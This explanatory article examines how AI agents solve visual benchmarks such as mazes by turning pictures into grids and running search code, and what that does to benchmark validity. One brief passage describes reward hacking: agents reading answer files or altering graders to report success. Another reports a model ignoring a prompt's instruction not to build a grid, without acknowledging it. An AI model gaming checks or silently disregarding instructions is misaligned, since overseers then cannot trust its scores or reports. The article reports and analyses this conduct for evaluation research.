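# Code and symbolic parsing as shortcuts in visual benchmarks for AI agents

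## What is a visual benchmark meant to measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

A visual benchmark is a fixed set of pictures, each with a question and a known answer, that researchers use to measure how well an AI model sees or reasons about space. Mazes and grid puzzles are common because a program can generate hundreds of them and check the answers automatically. Many current models can write and run programs, so a model may turn the picture into data, use an ordinary search program to find the answer, and score well on a test of spatial reasoning without doing much spatial reasoning.

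In April 2025 OpenAI released the model o3 and showed it solving a maze. The maze was a 404-by-404-pixel picture with black walls, one gap in the top border and one in the bottom. The code and running commentary in OpenAI's *Réfléchir avec des images* (2025) show that o3 solved it with a Python program, whereas a person would trace the corridors from the upper gap. It first tried to separate light pixels from dark ones, but every pixel came out as zero because the areas that looked white were transparent. So o3 read each pixel's transparency value instead, and treated transparent pixels as floor and the rest as wall. A scan of the border found openings between columns 195 and 208 at both the top and the bottom. o3 took the middle of each gap as start and finish and ran a breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the start one step at a time, so that the first route to reach the goal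 is also a shortest one. The program then drew the 1,144-pixel route in red. The whole job took 1 minute 44 seconds.

o3 is a multimodal model, meaning that it takes in images as well as text. A component called the vision encoder turns the image into numbers that the rest of the model can process, and this is the nearest thing the model has to sight. In the maze example o3 also worked as an agent: it could call a tool, here a Python interpreter, read what came back and call again, over many steps. The software around the model that makes this possible is the harness, which supplies the tools, the files, the time limit and the instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* spells out the consequence: anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. For visual tests one detail of the harness matters a great deal. A picture can reach the agent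 as an image shown to the vision encoder, and it can also sit on disk as a file that code can open. o3 had both.

A benchmark's score usually doesn't reflect how a model found its answers. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduces MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures. For each maze, the model must state whether the treasure is reachable, how long the shortest path is, and which moves make it up. A maze counts as solved only if all three answers are correct, and the score is the number of mazes solved, regardless of how the model solved them.

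Designers want to measure something more specific than whether the moves are correct. *Uni-MMMU* (2025), a broad benchmark that includes mazes on a six-by-six grid, says its maze task evaluates visual parsing, comprehension of spatial layout, multi-step spatial reasoning, and adherence to a complex output format. Its mazes have a fixed, plain style with few colours because the grader has to parse the pictures that models draw in reply. The same plainness could make it easier for an agent with a Python interpreter to parse the maze with code.

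### Constructs and validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Testers can't observe attributes such as anxiety or spatial ability directly, so they infer them from people's answers. For an AI benchmark, the construct is the ability that the designers want to measure, such as spatial reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that ability.

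Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree and thought it a mistake to conclude that a test simply "is valid". In their example, creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variation between people has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call on creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36 percent of the variation reflects creativity. The true share is between 36 and 84 percent, and more studies would narrow the range.

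They also recommended watching people work. A researcher named Lucas had done this and shown that a Navy aptitude test, the Relative Movement Test, drew on two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Two candidates could earn the same mark, one by picturing the movement and the other by calculating it. A person tracing the maze with a finger and o3 running its search program differ in nearly the same way.

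Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, rather than of the test itself. Scores depend on who is responding and in what setting, as well as on the questions. Messick extended this to scores for groups, institutions and objects, so it is reasonable to apply it to software. On this view, the validity of a maze benchmark can vary with the test conditions. The same hundred mazes can be weaker evidence of spatial reasoning when the model has Python than when it doesn't.

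Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Six-by-six mazes in flat colours test only a small part of spatial reasoning, because they involve no depth, hidden objects or movement. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also reflect something other than the construct, which can lower or raise them. A subject test in difficult prose underrates poor readers who know the subject. The output format in *Uni-MMMU* could likewise underrate a model that finds the path but garbles the notation, if the score is taken to measure spatial reasoning alone. Messick called the opposite effect "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when a candidate in a sight-reading exam happens to have practised the piece. Running a search program on a maze picture is another example, if the construct is spatial reasoning.

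Messick conceded that deciding what is irrelevant to a test is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is a proper part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Programming skill likewise contaminates a visual test meant to measure perception, but it belongs in one meant to measure what a system can get done.

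### What makes a route a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), an influential paper mainly about networks that learn a rule from training examples, defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the standard benchmark but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training data, but only shape was what Geirhos and colleagues call the intended solution.

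They also tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising given how poor a rat's colour vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. (The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

A search program fits only half of this definition, because it does well on the benchmark but need not fail when conditions change. Given a correct grid, breadth-first search solves a maze of any size with the walls in any position. Extraction, the step from the picture to the grid, can still fail. For agents, it therefore makes more sense to drop the requirement that a shortcut fail to transfer and keep the part about the construct. A shortcut is then a way to reach correct answers that does not need the construct the designers set out to measure.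 The same behaviour can therefore be a shortcut in a test of perception and legitimate in a test of practical competence.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an exploitable non-visual shortcut is any pattern that makes the visual input redundant. That suits the problem the paper studies, but it would not count o3's maze solution as a shortcut, since the program needed the picture.

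### Four ways to a correct answer

The simplest way to pass a visual test without using the image is to guess from the question text. Brown and colleagues found that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2". In the depth questions of another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 cases out of 64. Models can also use general knowledge. Without any images, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark covering many academic disciplines. A blind control, which removes the image and keeps everything else the same, can reveal when a model succeeds in these ways.

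A model can also solve a maze without tools by writing the picture out as a text grid and then trying paths through the grid in prose. Rodríguez Salgado disabled tool calls, and in April 2026 GPT-5.5 still solved 96 of 100 mazes at its medium reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude models show this method in their written reasoning, where they list the walls and open cells row by row and then try one route after another. The evidence for the top scorers is less direct. It is mainly how many words of reasoning they needed and how their scores rose when they were allowed more reasoning, which is consistent with a step-by-step search but doesn't show the search itself.

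With code available, the agent can, as o3 did, extract a symbolic state (a discrete description, such as a grid of wall and floor cells) and pass it to a solver. Code can extract this state by measuring pixels, or the model can read the grid from the image and type it in. Mazes are only one example. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MarrBench* that a program can find what changed between two pictures by subtracting one from the other, or find boundaries with a standard edge detector.

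Not every use of code on an image is a shortcut. In the same announcement as the maze, o3 received a photograph of a notebook with the writing upside down. It used code to rotate and crop the photograph, then read the words itself. Code may also contribute nothing to the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say what a glove in a street-food picture was made of. The agent wrote a Python snippet that only displayed the original image again, and then answered. A model without tools got the same question right on the first try. The paper also reports tests of two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 percent were also solved by at least one version without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent. Those tests used photographs, documents, charts and mathematics problems,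 so the results are weak evidence about mazes, where a solver can do the whole search. They are still enough reason not to count every tool call in a transcript as a shortcut.

Finally, an agent may get its score by reading the answer file or altering the grader to report success. Researchers call this tampering reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues cite an older, related case, an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Answers can also leak by accident. Before their main runs, Tang and colleagues found that the file accompanying one task listed video frames in an order that correlated with time. This clue was worth 28.9 points, and they fixed the problem.

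Tampering differs in kind from using a solver. An agent that extracts a grid from the picture and searches it finds a real path, which anyone can check against the picture. An agent that tampers has not solved the maze, so its score is false whether the benchmark is meant to measure the model's sight, what the agent can do, or anything else. A solution also doesn't count as tampering just because it is unexpected. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

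Code and symbolic parsing raise a different problem from guessing and tampering. Whether the model searches in words or calls a solver, it legitimately works out the correct answer from the picture, but it is unclear what the score measures.

### A claim about the model and a claim about the agent

Someone who publishes a high maze score may be claiming that the model perceives the layout and plans a route through it, or that the agent (the model with its particular harness and tools) can solve mazes supplied as image files. o3's red line is good evidence for the claim about the agent but very little evidence for the claim about the model. A customer who needs mazes solved cares about the agent claim. The dispute over whether code makes a score invalid is largely about which claim the score is meant to support.

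Tang and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. Let X be the picture, V the views of it that the harness shows to the model, and g(X) an answer that a program computes from the pixels. With the instructions and other non-image information held fixed,

I(X; g(X)) ≤ I(X; V) + I(X; g(X) | V)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells about another. The first term on the right is the information about the picture that the views contain. The second is whatever the program's answer reveals about the picture beyond those views. When the second term is above zero, Tang and colleagues argue, the score mixes the model's perception with the program's computation.

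The reverse does not follow, because the second term can be zero even if a program did all the tracing. This happens when the harness shows the model the entire picture at full resolution, since V then contains all of X. The formula counts what the harness displayed, which may be far more than the model understood.

Their benchmark, MarrBench, deals with this by sending the pictures in its 54 tasks only to the vision encoder. The agent writes a program that draws its answer, such as the outline of every gland in a microscope image, and the harness reruns that program in an environment without the pictures. Gemini 4 Argon led in November 2026 with 65.2 points out of 100. The score measures the model's perception, and Tang and colleagues say it does not measure "tool-augmented deployment".

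The drawing task that Tang and colleagues gave to ten models also measures more than perception, because a model has to express what it sees as code. A model that sees well but programs poorly would lose points, so the task removes what Messick calls irrelevant easiness but introduces irrelevant difficulty. All ten models earned more credit for getting the rough content right than for placing it on the exact pixels, and the results don't show whether the loss came from perception, memory or writing the program.

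## How does an agent turn a picture into a problem that code can solve?

When the harness leaves the picture on disk, as it did for o3, an agent can follow a fairly standard procedure. It inspects the picture, finds the grid or the objects, classifies each part by colour or shape, and records the result as a symbolic state. Then it runs a solver on that state and checks the answer against the picture before replying.

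In practice, agents go back and forth between these steps. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes a loop that Google built into that model. The model makes a plan, writes Python to crop, rotate, annotate or measure the image, and then examines the altered image. In January 2026, the model zoomed in on small details unprompted but still needed an explicit prompt to rotate an image or do arithmetic on its contents.

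### A worked maze

An invented example is a maze of 8 by 8 cells in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Black cells are walls, white cells are floor, the green cell is the start and the red cell is the goal.

The agent needs the number of cells along each side, which it can count by eye or work out from where the colours change. Dividing 1,024 by 8 gives cells of 128 pixels. If rows and columns count from 0, as they do in Python, the centre of the cell in row r and column c lies at

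x = 128c + 64, y = 128r + 64

The first centre is at (64, 64) and the last at (960, 960). A program reads the colour at all 64 centres and writes "#" for anything close to black, "." for anything close to white, and S and G for the green and red cells:

```
S . # . . . # .
# . # . # . . .
. . . . # # # .
. # # . . . # .
. . # # # # # .
# . . . # . . .
. # # . # # # .
. . . . . . # G
```

A picture of about a million pixels is now 64 symbols, 24 of them walls. The solver needs nothing else.

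Breadth-first search keeps a waiting list of cells, which at first holds only the start, numbered 0. The program takes the cell at the front of the list and finds its open neighbours above, below, left and right. Any neighbour without a number gets the next number up and joins the back of the list. Here is the result for the top left corner of the maze, four cells by four, with the corner's top right cell as the target:

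```
0 1 # 7
# 2 # 6
4 3 4 5
5 # # 6
```

The cell below the start is a wall, so only the cell to its right gets a 1. There is only one way forward until the cell numbered 3, where the route splits and two cells get a 4. Both leave the waiting list before any cell numbered 5. Because of this order, the first number a cell gets is always its true distance from the start. The left branch runs down towards a dead end, while the right branch reaches the target at 7. The program then recovers the route by stepping back from 7 to a neighbouring 6, then to a 5, and so on down to 0.

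On the whole maze, the same search reaches the goal in 18 moves. The player can be in at most 64 places, and the search visits each at most once, so a computer finishes almost instantly. Other puzzles have more states but are still small enough for a computer to search quickly. In a box-pushing puzzle, the program must track both the box and the player, which gives at most 36 × 35 = 1,260 combinations on a 6-by-6 grid. In its maze, o3 searched the picture's 163,216 pixels instead of cells.

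The last step before answering is to check the route. The agent can draw it over the original picture and look at the result, or have code confirm that no pixel along the line is black. The check has to use the picture because comparing the route with the array would miss any wall that the array lacks.

Sampling the centres works for this maze because its walls fill whole cells. In many other mazes, the walls are thin lines between cells, so every centre is white. The program then has to sample the middle of each border between neighbouring cells, and an 8-by-8 maze has 112 such borders.

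### Why extraction is the weak step

Since the search is reliable once the array is correct, most of the risk lies in getting the array right.

Suppose the agent reads each cell correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the grid unusable. The agent then produces a usable grid of n cells with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per cell | 64 cells (8 by 8) | 400 cells (20 by 20) |
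|---|---|---|
| 99% | 53% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 67% |

To get a 400-cell grid right 95 percent of the time, the agent could afford only about one mistake in every 7,800 cells.

A single misread cell does not always spoil the answer to a maze, because a mistake in a dead end usually changes nothing. But if the agent misreads the wall in row 4, column 5 of the invented maze as floor, the search returns a route of 14 moves through that wall instead of the correct 18. If it misreads a floor cell on the true route as wall, the search finds no route. In 26 of the 64 cells, a single misreading changes the reported length or leaves the search without an answer. In another 4, the length stays at 18 but the route may cross a wall, and errors in the other 34 are harmless. At 99 percent accuracy per cell, the agent would therefore report the right length about 77 percent of the time (ignoring the rare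 cases in which several errors interact), rather than the 53 percent expected if any error spoiled the grid.

The assumption that cell errors are independent is also doubtful. A model that reads a grid without code and loses its place in a row will get several neighbouring cells wrong. Code that measures pixels tends to get either every cell right or many wrong, because one bad colour threshold can misclassify every wall as floor. When errors cluster like this, more grids have no errors than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy.

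A wrong guess about the layout has a similar effect. Suppose the agent overlooks a 20-pixel white margin in the picture. In the 8-by-8 maze, all 64 sample points still land inside the right cells. In a 64-by-64 maze drawn in a picture of the same size, the cells are about 16 pixels wide, so the first sample point falls in the margin and the program records the first cell as floor, regardless of what it contains.

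Tests of models reading grids without code suggest that some were far from reaching 99 percent accuracy per cell in early 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to copy 15-by-15 grids by eye, without using code. The model got 90.6 percent of cells right when text symbols marked the filled cells, but only about 65 percent when the filled cells were plain squares. The 65 percent score overstates how well the model saw the squares, because most cells were empty and easy to get right. It found fewer than a third of the filled squares.

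In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash copied three-colour grids. Both were perfect at 3 by 3. At a larger size, Gemini still read 87.77 percent of cells correctly, but GPT-5-mini read only 33.73 percent, about what guessing among three colours would give. At 32 by 32, both were close to guessing. If errors were independent across cells, 87.77 percent accuracy would produce an error-free 64-cell grid only about once in 4,000 attempts.

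Stronger models read grids much better than this. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved almost all its mazes without tools, which would be very unlikely if it misread one cell in ten. For weaker models, code that measures pixels can be much more accurate than reading the picture directly, provided the picture is clean.

Code doesn't make extraction easy, either. The o3 transcript also appears in OpenAI's *Tänka med bilder* (2025), the Swedish edition of the announcement, and nearly all of o3's difficulties in it came before the search. o3 first scanned the border for gaps and found 1,616, one for every pixel on the edge of the picture, because a transparent rim one pixel wide surrounds the outer wall. It then thickened the walls in code to separate the inside of the maze from the outside, but got nothing useful. It also measured the spacing of the horizontal walls and found multiples of 16 pixels,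 but never used the result. The search found the goal on its first run. The English edition, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), lists the general problem as a limitation of the model, since a visual misreading can lead to a wrong answer even when the tool calls are sound.

### Other puzzles

An agent can represent a Sudoku puzzle as 81 cells, some already filled, with the constraint that each row, column and box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. A constraint solver fills in the rest, so the only visual work is reading the printed digits and their positions. The agent can often detect a misread digit because it leaves the puzzle with no solution, but it has no such check if it misses a wall in a maze.

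For spot-the-difference, a program subtracts one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, and any result far from zero is a difference. This works if the pictures line up exactly. If one is shifted by a single pixel, most outlines show up as differences, so the program has to align the pictures first.

A jigsaw becomes a problem of matching edges. Sixteen square tiles can fill a 4-by-4 frame in about 21 trillion ways, too many to try one by one, but there are only 480 ways to pair two tiles, 240 side by side and 240 one above the other. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) describes a program that scores each pairing by how poorly the colours and their gradients match across the seam, then uses the scores to build complete layouts and rank them. Ranking whole layouts matters. On one jigsaw, two other agents found good neighbours for the pieces but then typed in complete arrangements by hand,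 and both were wrong.

Mental rotation becomes coordinate geometry. Rotating a point (x, y) through an angle θ about the origin moves it to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

An agent that has the coordinates of a shape's corners can transform each corner and compare the result with the answer options. If an option matches only after a flip, it is a mirror image. For photographs and textures, a program can compare many small distinctive patches instead. Liu and colleagues describe a question in which the task was to pick the option that mirrors a given pattern. Their program counted how many patches matched before and after flipping the image. After the flip, options A, B and D each had 24 to 34 fewer matches and option C had 20 more, so the program answered C.

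Some programs need even less information from the picture. Another program by Liu and colleagues had to find how far to turn a tilted picture to set it upright. It measured only the tilt of the frame, which fits four possible corrections (40, 130, 220 and 310 degrees), and chose the one that appeared among the answer options.

All of these examples are two-dimensional. Extraction is harder in three dimensions, although the formula for rotation is not. Given a single drawing of a folded cube or a solid object, the agent has to work out hidden faces and depth before it can do any geometry.

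### Early systems

The method is older than today's agents. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, introduced VisProg, which used the language model GPT-3 to write short programs to answer questions about pictures. GPT-3 received the question and some example questions with matching programs, but not the picture. The program it wrote could call any of 20 ready-made modules, including an object finder, a face detector and a network that answers simple questions about images.

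To determine whether a small truck was to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, VisProg's program found the people, cropped the area to one side of them, and used a question-answering network to check whether the crop contained a small truck. On a subset of GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, VisProg scored 50.5 percent, against 47.8 for the question-answering network alone. Gupta and Kembhavi checked about 100 samples per task by hand and found that faulty programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16 percent of samples. On a task with pairs of images, perception was the bigger problem, and they estimated that a better question-answering network could raise performance by up to 24 percent.

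Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had OpenAI's code model Codex write ordinary Python instead. Asked how many muffins each child in a photograph could have for it to be fair, the program found 8 muffins and 2 children and divided. The symbolic state here is just two numbers, and the answer is only as good as the object detector's count. (Because the program rounds down, a count of 9 muffins would also have given 4, but a count of 7 would have given 3.)

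On RefCOCO, where a system must locate the object that a phrase describes, ViperGPT scored 72.0 percent. Its object detector scored 55.0 percent on its own, so the program added 17 points. ViperGPT still trailed the best system trained specifically for the task, which scored 94.0 percent.

In both systems, a language model planned the work without access to the picture, and separate networks analyzed it. A current multimodal agent both plans the work and analyzes the picture.

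### Two systems from 2026

*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) describes a system that strictly separates extraction from solving. The model has five tools for inspecting the picture. One crops it, one reads pixel colours, one brings out edges, and two locate patches of a given colour. The model records what it finds as a symbolic state in a JSON object, a plain text list of named values. It then writes a program that receives this object but has no access to the image. If the answer looks wrong, the model can correct the state or the program separately. It gets up to 22 calls per puzzle and no template for the state.

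In one example, a box-pushing puzzle, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked without tools and put the flag in the wrong place, missed a wall directly above the box, and proposed two downward pushes. With Vis2State, it recorded the positions of the box, flag, player and walls. The program then determined that the player had nowhere to stand for a downward push, and found the correct minimum of four pushes.

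Jin and colleagues tested the system in November 2026 on 5,968 multiple-choice questions from four puzzle benchmarks. They also tested the same DeepSeek model with only parts of the system to see what each part contributed. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Set-up | AlgoPuzzleVQA | VisualPuzzles | VisuLogic | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 82.3 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 85.2 |
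| Python only | 90.0 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| Inspection tools only | 92.1 | 72.0 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| Both | 96.9 | 73.5 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
| Vis2State | 97.8 | 75.0 | 49.1 | 93.3 |

The model scored higher with only inspection tools than with only Python on all four benchmarks, which fits the idea that extraction is the weak step. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, which has 18 kinds of algorithmic puzzle, accuracy rose from 41 to 100 percent on mazes and from 57 to 100 percent on box pushing. The explicit state helped most clearly on VisuLogic, where adding it to the same tools raised the score by six points. It also made the model write 1.7 to 2.8 times as much as it did with those tools alone.

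Jin and colleagues had the 1,709 wrong answers that DeepSeek gave without tools sorted by type, and misperception was the most common type of error on three of the four benchmarks. Vis2State corrected 75.9 percent of the errors in search and calculation but only 55.4 percent of the errors in perception. These shares are approximate because DeepSeek itself did most of the sorting, with GPT-6 Astra and the researchers handling the unclear cases.

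Another test checked whether the programs depend on the state. The researchers took 400 puzzles that the system had solved, edited each state so that the correct answer changed, and reran the same program. It gave the new correct answer in 383 cases. This also means that if the system misreads a wall in the picture, the program will usually solve the wrong puzzle.

Vis2State helped least where the state is hard to write down. In VisuLogic's "Spatiality" category, which includes folding and rotation, DeepSeek's score rose only from 37.7 to 39.8 percent, and GLM-5.3-Flash's stayed at 29.9 percent.

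VisualCoding, from October 2026, goes further by moving the solving from the agent to a program written in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one program for each family of puzzles, tests it on training examples with known answers, and revises it based on the failures. The system then freezes the program. On a new puzzle, the program extracts the problem from the picture and searches for a solution. If the program's measurements look reliable, the system returns its answer directly. Otherwise, the ordinary agent takes over.

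Liu and colleagues tested this on 2,960 questions from 69 puzzle families. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 66.8 to 76.1 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and from 43.4 to 68.6 percent with the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Three families from TIR-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, show why the weaker model gained more. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the agent's usual tools and then with VisualCoding.

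| Model | Jigsaw | Maze | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 → 95.0 | 90.0 → 100 | 92.0 → 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.0 → 95.0 | 68.8 → 100 | 80.0 → 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.2 → 95.0 | 57.5 → 100 | 42.0 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0 → 95.0 | 37.5 → 100 | 44.0 → 100 |

The final scores match because all four models share the same programs and Liu and colleagues reused those programs' stored answers. On mazes, the usual agents were more than 50 points apart, but the gap disappears with VisualCoding. You therefore can't tell from a maze score in this set-up which model was running or how well it sees.

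Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer jigsaws when it could choose whether to use a program than the program solved by answering directly. The program's direct answers were right for 95.0 percent of the jigsaws. Gemini solved 72.5 percent when it received the program as callable code that it could use or ignore, and 33.8 percent when it received only a written description of the procedure. In another comparison, on 268 TIR-Bench questions, the model saw the program's answer before giving its own. It corrected four wrong answers and changed ten right answers to wrong ones.

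VisualCoding needs labelled examples from the same puzzle family, which an agent new to a benchmark doesn't normally have. Vis2State needs none, so its results better indicate what an ordinary agent might do. The frozen programs also don't suit every puzzle. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, only 27 of the 69 families had a program that passed the system's own checks. In one of those 27, a puzzle task from the MIRA benchmark, accuracy fell from 52.9 to 23.5 percent.

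## Do models use the same method when they have no tools?

Frozen programs made four models score the same on mazes, so an obvious remedy is to switch code off and test each model without it. Rodríguez Salgado did this with MazeBench in March 2026 and added newer models in April. The results suggest that the models still split the task into extraction and search, but did both in words.

### The MazeBench study

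MazeBench has 110 computer-generated mazes in a pixel-art style, divided into nine groups. One group of eight nearly empty grids tests whether a model can read the picture at all. Five groups each vary one feature: grid size, share of walls, impassable trap tiles, an outer border or colour scheme. Another group contains only mazes with no route, and another combines the difficulties. These eight groups contain the 100 core mazes. The ninth group has ten 20-by-20-cell mazes, which Rodríguez Salgado scored separately.

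Every model received the same instructions and had no tools. The paper counts 19 combinations of model and setting, although its main results list 21. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models he varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before answering. Here are the core mazes solved out of 100:

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
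| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | – |

At their default settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79, Gemini 3 Flash 53, and two Qwen models from Alibaba 15 and 11.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight nearly empty mazes, where the route is a straight line, but only 7 of the other 92. When it could write at length, it solved 96 of the 100, so its vision encoder must have been picking up most of the walls. Rodríguez Salgado concludes from the perfect score on the nearly empty mazes that the model reads the pictures correctly and fails only at planning, but that score is weak evidence because those mazes have almost no walls to read.

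Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 wrote about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per maze, which leaves little room for anything beyond the answer. At medium reasoning effort, it wrote about 2,100.

Rodríguez Salgado reports tokens per solved maze, which is all the tokens a model wrote, including in failed attempts, divided by the number of mazes it solved. GPT-5.5 needed 1,096 tokens per solve at low effort and 2,172 at medium. Gemini 3 Flash needed 15,171, and Opus 4.6 without reasoning needed 22,818. This measure exaggerates the differences in how much the models write, because weak models solve few mazes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 14 times as many tokens per solve as GPT-5.5 at low effort, but only about 8 times as many per attempt.

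Recognizing that a maze has no route also took reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 misclassified 25 of the 28 such mazes in the core set as solvable. At medium effort, it misclassified only 6. A search would explain the improvement, since showing that no route exists requires checking every place reachable from the start.

### A search in prose

Applied to the four-by-four corner of the invented maze in the previous section, with the top right cell as the target, the Claude models' written search would look something like this:

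```
Row 0: start, open, wall, target
Row 1: wall, open, wall, open
Row 2: open, open, open, open
Row 3: open, wall, wall, open
Right, right... no, (0,2) is a wall.
Right, down, down, left, down... dead end.
Right, down, down, right, right, up, up. That's 7 moves.
```

In one example, Opus 4.6 listed the cells of a maze row by row, started moving right, found a wall at row 1, column 3, and tried another way. It found an 11-move route, considered a 15-move route, and kept the shorter one.

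In the visible traces, Opus 4.6 followed one route until it failed and then tried another. Rodríguez Salgado describes the method as "effectively BFS in prose", but it is looser than breadth-first search (BFS), which extends all routes at the same pace. A model that tries routes one at a time has to compare the ones it finds, and it can easily stop before it finds the shortest.

In this case the answer was wrong for a different reason. Opus 4.6 had written out the 8-by-8 maze as 10 by 10. It made the same mistake elsewhere, reading an empty 5-by-5 grid as 7 by 7 and a 9-by-9 maze as 11 by 11. The 9-by-9 maze has no route, but Opus 4.6 gave a 14-step route that ran through walls.

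### Replacing the picture with the correct grid

If a model fails because it copies the maze badly, it should do much better with a correct copy. Rodríguez Salgado therefore gave two Claude models the 100 core mazes as text, with a symbol marking each cell as start, goal, floor, wall or trap. Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 mazes instead of 6, and Opus 4.7 solved 90 instead of 31. Opus 4.7 also used 2,285 tokens per solve instead of 13,189.

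The comparison for Sonnet isn't quite fair, because the 6 comes from a run without reasoning and the 80 from a run at low effort. With low effort in both runs, Sonnet went from 2 to 80, so the mismatch slightly understated the gap. Nobody ran Sonnet on the text grids without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the 80 depends on being able to write out a search. Opus 4.7 ran at low effort both times.

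Most of these two models' failures on pictures came from extracting the grid. The remaining 10 to 20 mazes show that a correct grid doesn't guarantee a correct search. The test is less informative about GPT-5.5, which did well from pictures and never received the text version.

### Telling the model not to build a grid

The models may search this way only because the standard prompt asks for the grid size and an exact list of moves. To check, Rodríguez Salgado wrote a second prompt that forbade text grids and step-by-step search and asked the model to trace the path by eye, as a person would. On 20 mazes, GPT-5.4 at low effort solved 17 with this prompt and 19 with the standard one.

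A difference of two mazes could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have searched a grid as usual despite the instruction, or it may have followed the instruction and solved 17 mazes some other way, which would count against the paper's conclusion. There is no way to tell which, because OpenAI doesn't show the model's full reasoning.

Sonnet 4.6 is easier to judge because its reasoning under the same prompt began "Let me map out the walls" and then listed them row by row. It never mentioned that this broke the instruction. This is good evidence that a prompt can fail to stop a model from building a grid, but it comes from a model that solves very few of these mazes from pictures.

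### How much of the conclusion holds up

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models, including the best, search by brute force in text, and that this is fundamentally different from how people solve mazes. He collected no data on people, though, and only asserts that a person can trace even a 20-by-20 maze in seconds.

*Effects of maze appearance on maze solving* (Semizer, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes human maze solving as a multistep process that usually takes more than a glance. People follow a path, choose a direction at each junction, and have to remember which branches they have ruled out. The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which people took longer when the route was longer or had more turns. So needing more computation for a harder maze doesn't distinguish a model from a person.

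The difference in speed between people and GPT-5.5 may also be small. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, participants solved 95 percent of a different set of mazes in under 20 seconds. GPT-5.5 averaged 13.5 seconds per MazeBench maze at low effort and 28.6 at medium.

People and models probably still work from different information. People can use peripheral vision to see some of the path ahead, and the look of the maze affects them. In an experiment by Semizer and colleagues, 24 people took longer on 5-by-5 mazes with thick paths than on the same mazes with thin ones. Converting a maze to a text grid removes path thickness, so thickness shouldn't slow a search through that grid.

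The hardest mazes provide weaker support than the paper suggests. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 solved 4 of the ten 20-by-20 mazes. Three of those four have no route, so it found a correct path in only one of the seven that do. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to the output limit of 8,192 tokens, which is too small for a long search. But only two of the six failures hit the limit. In another, the model wrongly reported that there was no route. In the other three, it gave the right length, but its moves matched none of the accepted paths. The failures didn't follow route length either, since GPT-5.5 solved a maze of 37 steps and failed on mazes of 28 and 30.

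Some of those three answers may have been correct. The answer key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, but a maze can have more. On an open grid, a goal four columns across and four rows down from the start has 70 shortest paths.

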